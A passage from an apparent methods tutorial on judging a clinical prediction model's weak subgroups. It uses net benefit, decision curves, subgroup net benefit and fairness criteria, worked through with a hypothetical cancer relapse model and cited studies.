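The analyst also has to ask the clinicians what early detection leads to. Finding a relapse two months sooner helps only if some treatment works better when started sooner. A patient whose cancer has already survived one treatment may have fewer options. A false alarm means scans, travel and worry for the patient, and sometimes a biopsy. These burdens can also differ between slices.

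#### How many patients does the error affect?

Previously treated patients account for 108 missed relapses. Patients taking steroids had 18 missed relapses in the confirmation half, so perhaps 36 in the whole held-out set. The two counts overlap. If 20 of the 36 had also been treated before, the steroid slice adds only 16 patients, and improving the model for previously treated patients might help some of those 16 as well.

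A slice with three missed relapses a year could take priority over slices with more misses if all three patients had a good chance of cure.

#### What would clinicians do without the model?

If doctors alone would catch only 40% of relapses among previously treated patients, as assumed earlier, these patients are better off with the model, even though it performs poorly on them.

The answer changes if the clinic used to give closer follow-up to all previously treated patients. Using the model would then take that closer follow-up away from 612 patients, 108 of whom relapse. Analysts often skip the question of what the clinic did before the model because the answer is not in the dataset, but it can determine whether a weak slice is an emergency.

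#### Can anyone repair it?

Ranking slices only by the size of the gap can direct effort where it does no good. For previously treated patients, recalibration (multiplying their predicted risks by 1.5) already helps, and the developer can add the missing predictor. But nobody yet knows why the model misses relapses in patients taking steroids.

### Net benefit

Net benefit puts missed relapses and false alarms on a single scale, and the clinic's threshold supplies the exchange rate. Call the benefit of closer follow-up to a patient who will relapse B, and its harm to a patient who will not H. At the threshold risk t the clinic has no preference between acting and waiting, so the expected benefit equals the expected harm:

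t × B = (1 − t) × H

H ÷ B = t ÷ (1 − t)

At a threshold of 20%, the ratio is 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or one quarter, so the clinic accepts up to four false alarms per relapse caught. The threshold can also be calculated from the relative harms, as in *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models*. If missing a cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary procedure, the threshold should be 1 ÷ (4 + 1), or 20%.

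Net benefit subtracts the false alarms, at this rate, from the outcomes the model catches:

net benefit = [true positives − false positives × t ÷ (1 − t)] ÷ patients

In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) compare net benefit with the profit of a wine importer who earns dollars and spends euros, and so needs an exchange rate to subtract costs from income. Net benefit is measured in true positives per patient, so a net benefit of 0.07 is equivalent to finding seven cases in every 100 patients with no false positives.

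For previously treated patients, the model's net benefit is (132 − 56 ÷ 4) ÷ 800, or 0.148. For previously untreated patients, it is (448 − 528 ÷ 4) ÷ 3,200, or 0.099. Net benefit is higher in the previously treated patients, the weak slice, because relapse is more common there and net benefit cannot exceed the event rate.

Dividing net benefit by the event rate gives standardised net benefit, which has a maximum of 1. This puts the two slices in the expected order, with 0.49 for previously treated patients and 0.56 for the rest. Van Calster and colleagues report that decision scientists object to standardising because a model's usefulness depends partly on the number of outcomes at stake.

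### Gain over the default policies

A clinic without a model could flag everyone or no one. A better test of a model in a slice is how much its net benefit exceeds that of the better of these two policies. Flagging no one always has a net benefit of 0. Flagging all 800 previously treated patients catches all 240 relapses but raises 560 false alarms, for a net benefit of (240 − 560 ÷ 4) ÷ 800, or 0.125.

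| Net benefit | Never treated before | Treated before, original model | Treated before, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.099 | 0.148 | 0.186 |
| Flag everyone | −0.031 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Flag no one | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gain over the better default | 0.099 | 0.023 | 0.061 |

The original model helps never-treated patients about four times as much per person as it helps previously treated ones. Recalibration nearly triples the gain in the weak slice. The model's net benefit across all 4,000 patients, 0.109, shows neither result. Both default policies score exactly 0 overall because the overall event rate happens to equal the threshold.

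Where flagging everyone is the better default, Vickers and colleagues recommend expressing the gain as unnecessary interventions avoided, which is the gain divided by the exchange rate (here one quarter). For previously treated patients, using the original model is equivalent to sparing 9 in every 100 an unnecessary follow-up without missing any relapses. The equivalent figure for the recalibrated model is 24 in every 100.

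#### Why the gain is small

Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, reduces the comparison to two event rates that most clinicians can read at a glance:

- The model beats flagging no one if the event rate among flagged patients is above the threshold.
- The model beats flagging everyone if the event rate among unflagged patients is below the threshold.

Among previously treated patients, 70.2% of those the model flags relapse, so using it is much better than doing nothing. But 17.6% of those it doesn't flag also relapse, just under the 20% risk at which the clinic would want to act. Recalibration lowers that rate to 12.1%.

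The 17.6% has a 95% interval of about 15% to 21%, so flagging every previously treated patient could be just as good. Vickers and colleagues argue that this should not change the choice, because a clinic has to do something and the rational course is usually the option with the highest expected benefit, whether or not the difference is statistically significant. They think intervals can help decide whether to collect more data. Their argument seems right for a clinic choosing between policies today, and following it here would also spare the clinic 612 extra follow-ups. The argument is weaker for slices that an analyst found by searching, because the estimate is likely to be biased.

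#### Decision curves

A decision curve plots a model's net benefit over the range of thresholds that reasonable clinicians might use, alongside the net benefit of treating everyone and of treating no one. For the ADNEX ovarian tumour model, that range was 5% to 40%, based on discussions with clinicians in several countries. At the usual threshold of 10%, ADNEX has a net benefit of 0.44, compared with about 0.43 for operating on everyone as if the tumour were malignant. Nearly half the women had a malignant tumour, and treating everyone is hard to improve on when the outcome is that common.

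The model also adds little for previously treated patients if the clinic lowers its threshold to 10%. Its net benefit is then 0.227, only slightly above the 0.222 from flagging everyone. A doctor who would accept nine false alarms to catch one relapse could follow up the whole slice closely.

Miscalibration alone can make a model useless. *Development and Temporal Validation of Machine Learning Models for Hyponatremia Risk* (2026) studies low blood sodium in older people, among whom it is rare. The original model had no net benefit at any threshold. After recalibration, it gained about two net true positives per 10,000 people screened at a threshold of 0.2%, while flagging everyone did net harm. The single correction did not suit every slice, and the largest remaining error was among people aged 65 to 69, whose risk the model still overestimated by about half.

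#### Paying for the repair

In theory any increase in net benefit is worth having, but a repair may also have drawbacks. Vickers and colleagues describe a way to include them. Clinicians decide the most patients they would put through an extra test to find one case if the test were perfect, and the analyst subtracts the reciprocal of that number from the net benefit. Suppose a repair to the relapse model needed a second blood sample, and the clinicians would take at most 100 samples to find one relapse. The analyst would then subtract 0.01. If the repair raised net benefit by 0.038, as recalibration does without an extra test, it would still be worth making.

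### Subgroup net benefit

Ordinary net benefit is 0 for any group in which nobody gets treatment, although the same neglect does far more harm to a group with more disease. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, therefore add the group's starting point back in:

subgroup net benefit = 1 − event rate + λ × net benefit

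The factor λ is the share of the outcome's harm that treatment removes in a patient who has it or would get it. The proposed value is the relative risk reduction from treatment studies. A group scores 1 if nobody in it has the outcome, and 0 if everybody has it and nobody gets treatment.

#### Diabetes by ethnicity

The main example is a model that predicts type 2 diabetes within five years, built and tested on 477,558 people in UK Biobank, a large British research database. Doctors would refer anyone with a predicted risk of 15% or more to a diet and exercise programme. λ was 0.58 because one such programme cut new cases by 58% in a trial. The figures below are per 10,000 people, for a model that includes ethnicity as a predictor.

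| Group | Nobody referred | With the model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 9,801 | 9,808 | 7 |
| Other | 9,679 | 9,690 | 11 |
| Black | 9,572 | 9,597 | 25 |
| Asian | 9,380 | 9,435 | 55 |

The gap between the White and Asian groups narrowed by 48 per 10,000 (95% interval 32 to 66). A version without ethnicity underestimated risk in the Asian group and gave it 32 fewer per 10,000 (16 to 49). Referring a random 5% of people also narrowed the gap, by 25, but the false alarms left both groups worse off than no referrals at all.

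The estimates for the smaller groups are based on few cases. About 94% of the participants were White, and only 640 Asian and 320 Black participants developed diabetes.

#### Lung screening with too few scans

The second model is used to select people for lung cancer scans, with a threshold of 1.5% and a λ of 0.20 for lung cancer deaths. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues tested it on 480,488 people and compared fifths of the population by social deprivation. Without screening, the most deprived fifth scored 9,933 per 10,000 and the least deprived 9,975. Screening with the model added 5.0 to the score of the most deprived fifth, 2.1 to the next and less to the others, so the gap between the most and least deprived fifths narrowed from 42 to 38.

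At the 1.5% threshold, the model selected just under 5% of people for a scan. The researchers then supposed that the health service could scan only 3%, or only 1%. Under such a limit, a lower threshold for the most deprived fifth gives them more of the scans and leaves fewer for everyone else. The researchers calculated every pair of thresholds, one for the most deprived fifth and one for everyone else, for which no other pair gave more benefit to both the whole population and the most deprived fifth.

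| Capacity | Largest difference for the whole population | Largest difference for the most deprived fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 3% of people | 0.8 per 10,000 | 4.2 per 10,000 |
| 1% of people | 0.7 per 10,000 | 2.8 per 10,000 |

Favouring the most deprived group therefore led to only a small loss for the population as a whole. This may not hold for other diseases, and the loss would be larger if the model were less accurate for the deprived group.

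#### The relapse example on this scale

Suppose closer follow-up prevents 30% of the harm from a relapse (λ = 0.3). Per 10,000 patients, previously treated patients start with a score of 7,000 and the others with 8,250, a gap of 1,250. The original model raises these scores to 7,443 and 8,546, which narrows the gap to 1,104. Recalibration raises the previously treated patients' score to 7,557 and narrows the gap to 989.

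The original model narrows the gap even though it misses 45% of relapses among previously treated patients, the worse-off group. Almost any model would narrow it, because that group has more relapses to find. Flagging every previously treated patient would have brought the group to 7,375, only 68 below what the model achieves. A narrower gap is therefore weak evidence that a model serves a slice well, so the analyst should report subgroup net benefit alongside the gain over the better default.

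### What the calculation assumes

Net benefit assumes that the threshold is known and correct. Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues (2026), in *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, point out that thresholds express values and that clinicians often work with a range of acceptable risks, not just one. They also complain that few studies report net benefit at clinically relevant thresholds. Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues (2026), in *The continuous net benefit*, extend the method beyond a single threshold to models that inform a continuum of decisions.

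Some studies choose thresholds for statistical convenience. *Accelerometry and dual-scale neighborhood indicators for screening of MoCA-defined cognitive impairment* plots its decision curves over thresholds within 20 percentage points of the event rate in the data. That rate measures how common impairment is among the patients studied, which need not have anything to do with how many false alarms a doctor should accept.

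#### Thresholds that should differ by slice

The right threshold depends on how well treatment works. Vickers and colleagues imagine a drug that prevents 10% of heart attacks and causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of patients. Among patients with a 10% risk of heart attack, the drug prevents heart attacks in 1%, so its benefit equals its harm. If it prevented 20% of heart attacks, benefit would equal harm at a 5% risk.

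Closer follow-up could also do less for previously treated patients, who may have fewer treatments left. If catching a relapse in this slice were worth half as much, each false alarm would offset half a caught relapse instead of a quarter, and the threshold would rise from 20% to 33%. The analyst can check whether recalibration would still be worthwhile. It catches 48 more relapses and adds 70 false alarms, which offset 17.5 caught relapses (70 ÷ 4) at the clinic's usual values. Recalibration is therefore worthwhile as long as a caught relapse in this slice is worth at least 36% (17.5 ÷ 48) of what the clinic assumes. That judgment belongs to oncologists, few of whom would put the value that low.

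#### Adding up slices that value treatment differently

Pooling slices causes a further problem when treatment benefit differs between them. *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two equal-sized groups that have the same event rate and threshold. Treating a sick patient adds 60 points of quality of life in one group and 45 in the other, and the model misses more cases in the group that gains more. Across both groups, the model's net benefit is 0.469, against 0.467 for treating everyone, so the model appears better. But average quality of life is 91.49 with the model and 91.50 with treating everyone. The difference is tiny, and the example shows only that the two measures can disagree.

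Weighting slices by how much their patients benefit from treatment can change the overall conclusion only when the model does better than the alternative in one slice and worse in another. A real example is SCORE2, a European model of ten-year cardiovascular risk, used with a 3% risk threshold for starting cholesterol-lowering drugs. Compared with treating everyone, its net benefit was 0.0016 lower in men, 0.0034 higher in women and 0.0009 higher overall. The drugs cut cardiovascular events by 28% in men and 15% in women, so treating a man who would otherwise have an event is worth about 1.87 times as much as treating such a woman. If that ratio exceeded 2.16, the model would be worse overall than treating everyone. This would happen if the drugs cut women's events by only 12%.

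Wang and colleagues chose the 3% threshold to produce this conflict, and they expect that recalibration would remove the loss in men. They add that people who evaluate an existing model often lack the data to recalibrate it, which is usually the case for hospitals that buy commercial software.

The relapse model beats both default policies in both slices, so that result holds however the slices are weighted. A choice between two versions of the model may depend on the weights. Suppose a retrained version raises net benefit by 0.030 for the 800 previously treated patients and lowers it by 0.006 for the 3,200 never-treated patients. The gain is equivalent to catching 24 more relapses and the loss to catching about 19 fewer, so the retrained version looks better if a caught relapse counts equally in both groups. If catching a relapse is worth more than 1.25 times as much in never-treated patients,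 the retrained version does net harm.

Kerr, Brown and colleagues warned in 2016 that thresholds and event rates can differ between subgroups, so nobody should use the curve for all patients to make decisions for a subgroup. But Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg argued in 2017 that the whole population should come first, and that claims of different conclusions for different subgroups need compelling evidence because subgroup data are usually limited. For a slice that has already passed a confirmation test, the first view is more useful. The second is a good reason to leave slices with 20 or 30 outcomes out of this calculation.

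### What should the clinic aim for?

Net benefit measures progress towards an aim, but people disagree about the aim. Many formal fairness criteria are mathematically incompatible, so the choice between them depends on the clinical use and the kind of disparity, according to Neher and Wolfson. The main positions lead to different stopping points in the relapse example.

#### Equal accuracy

One aim is for the model to have the same sensitivity and specificity in every slice. The study of cognitive impairment applied a version of this aim by setting a tolerance of 0.10 for differences in error rates by sex, age and education. If a gap was larger, the researchers tried changing thresholds or reweighting the data. The rule is easy to check and does not require agreement on the value of detecting a case.

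For previously treated patients, the clinic would lower the threshold until the model caught 80% of relapses, as it does for everyone else. It would flag about 45 of the 82 patients whose original predictions were between 10% and 13.3%, in addition to those recalibration already flags. The other 37 or so would remain unflagged, although their relapse rate is 27%, well above the clinic's own threshold. Net benefit would rise to about 0.190. Specificity in the slice would be about 72%, against 80% for other patients, so accuracy would still differ between the two groups.

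#### The best achievable accuracy in each slice

The alternative is to make predictions as accurate as possible for each group, act at the threshold that reflects the benefits and harms of treatment, and accept any gap in sensitivity that remains. Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, tested this on a large scale. They used insurance records of 5.8 million Americans to predict ten-year cardiovascular risk, which guides the use of statins. They compared four approaches:

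- one model trained on everyone;
- a separate model for each group;
- training that penalised differences between groups in AUROC, log loss or error rates;
- training that concentrated on whichever group was doing worst.

The model trained on everyone usually had the highest AUROC in each group, though separate models for each group came close in some of the larger ones. Training for equality across groups or for the worst-performing group typically gave no group more net benefit than ordinary training with a sensibly chosen threshold, but it improved calibration for some groups.

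Pfohl and colleagues assumed that the records measure outcomes equally well in every group and that there is enough treatment for everyone who qualifies. The first is a strong assumption for insurance data. Records also ended early for about 82% of people, so the ten-year results depend heavily on statistical corrections. Even so, the result is a good reason to doubt that equalising error rates during training helps patients.

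In the relapse example, the clinic would flag the groups of previously treated patients whose true risk is at least 20%, which on these data means everyone with an original prediction of 10% or more. The model would catch 202 of the 240 relapses, with 186 false alarms and a net benefit of 0.194. Sensitivity would be 84%, higher than for never-treated patients, but this difference would not need correcting.

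#### The most help for the worst-off

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues equate health equity with raising the net benefit of the subgroup where it is lowest. With unlimited capacity, this gives the same result as making predictions as accurate as possible, because improving one group's predictions does not reduce another group's benefit. The two aims lead to different results when capacity is limited.

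Suppose the clinic can give closer follow-up to only 1,164 patients, the number the original model flags. The recalibrated model flags 118 more, all previously treated, and 48 of them (41%) relapse. To make room, the clinic could drop the 118 never-treated patients with the lowest predicted risks above 20%. If 26 of those patients relapse (22%), the exchange serves both aims, and the clinic catches 22 more relapses with the same workload.

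If the clinic went further and gave places to previously treated patients at 15% risk while turning away never-treated patients at 25%, it would help the worse-off group but reduce the total benefit. Calculation can't settle whether that is right, because it is a decision about how to distribute care. Adding places would avoid the choice.

On the evidence so far, the soundest working aim is the best achievable accuracy in each slice, provided the outcomes are reliable. Equal accuracy is more useful as a check for problems. A 25-point gap in sensitivity is an excellent reason to investigate, but closing it exactly is not a medical goal. Concern for the worst-off should determine where scarce places go and which repair the developer starts first. A 2026 review in *The Lancet Digital Health*, summarised in *Fairness gaps persist in clinical AI metrics*, likewise concluded that no single fairness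 measure is enough and that assessment should include the decisions a model supports.

### The decision record

The analysis of each weak slice should end in one of five decisions, with a name beside it.

- **Fix now:** the error crosses the threshold, harms patients and has a repair that works.
- **Restrict use:** the model does no better than a default policy in the slice, and something safer can replace it.
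- **Warn:** the weakness is real, but the cause is unknown and the model still helps. Staff see a notice beside the prediction.
- **Watch:** the evidence is too thin to act on.
- **Accept:** the error does not change decisions, or no better option exists.

The record for the relapse model might look like this. The figures for kidney failure are new.

| Slice | Finding | Decision | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
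| Treated before | 108 missed relapses; recalibration recovers 48 | Fix now: recalibrate, then add treatment history to the model | Head of the cancer clinic, with the developer |
| Marker not measured | Model fills in a normal value and flags nobody | Restrict use: no prediction until the result arrives | Head of the cancer clinic, with the laboratory |
| Taking steroids | 14 of 32 relapses caught in new patients; cause unknown | Warn: doctors judge follow-up themselves | The patient's oncologist, case by case |
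| Treated before and 75 or over | 14 of 30 relapses caught; difference from younger patients may be chance | Watch: measure again after another year | Head of the cancer clinic, on the analyst's report |
| Follow-up at a partner hospital | O/E ratio of 0.70, probably because relapses go unrecorded | Watch: obtain the records and do not recalibrate | Data managers at both hospitals |
| Kidney failure | Average prediction 45%, observed rate 35% | Accept: nearly all these patients need closer follow-up either way | Head of the cancer clinic |

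The row for unmeasured markers uses the earlier illustration of 500 patients, 100 of whom relapse. The model flags none of them, so its net benefit is 0. Flagging everyone also scores 0, because the 400 false alarms cancel out the 100 caught relapses. With marker results from the laboratory, the clinic can flag the 100 patients with high levels and catch 40 relapses with 60 false alarms, for a net benefit of 0.05. Waiting a short time for the blood test is therefore better than any policy the clinic could apply without it.

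The analyst supplies the figures but should not choose the threshold or decide how much a caught relapse is worth. The clinicians responsible for the patients should make those judgements, and patients from the slice should have a say, since both kinds of error affect them. The developer can explain which weaknesses can be fixed and what that would take, but should not decide whether a weakness is acceptable, because it has an interest in the answer.

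Each entry also needs a date and a condition for reopening it. The kidney failure entry holds only while the threshold is 20%. If the clinic ran short of places and raised the threshold to 40%, the average prediction of 45% would be above it and the true risk of 35% below it. The error, which had made no difference before, would then start to put patients on the wrong side of the threshold.
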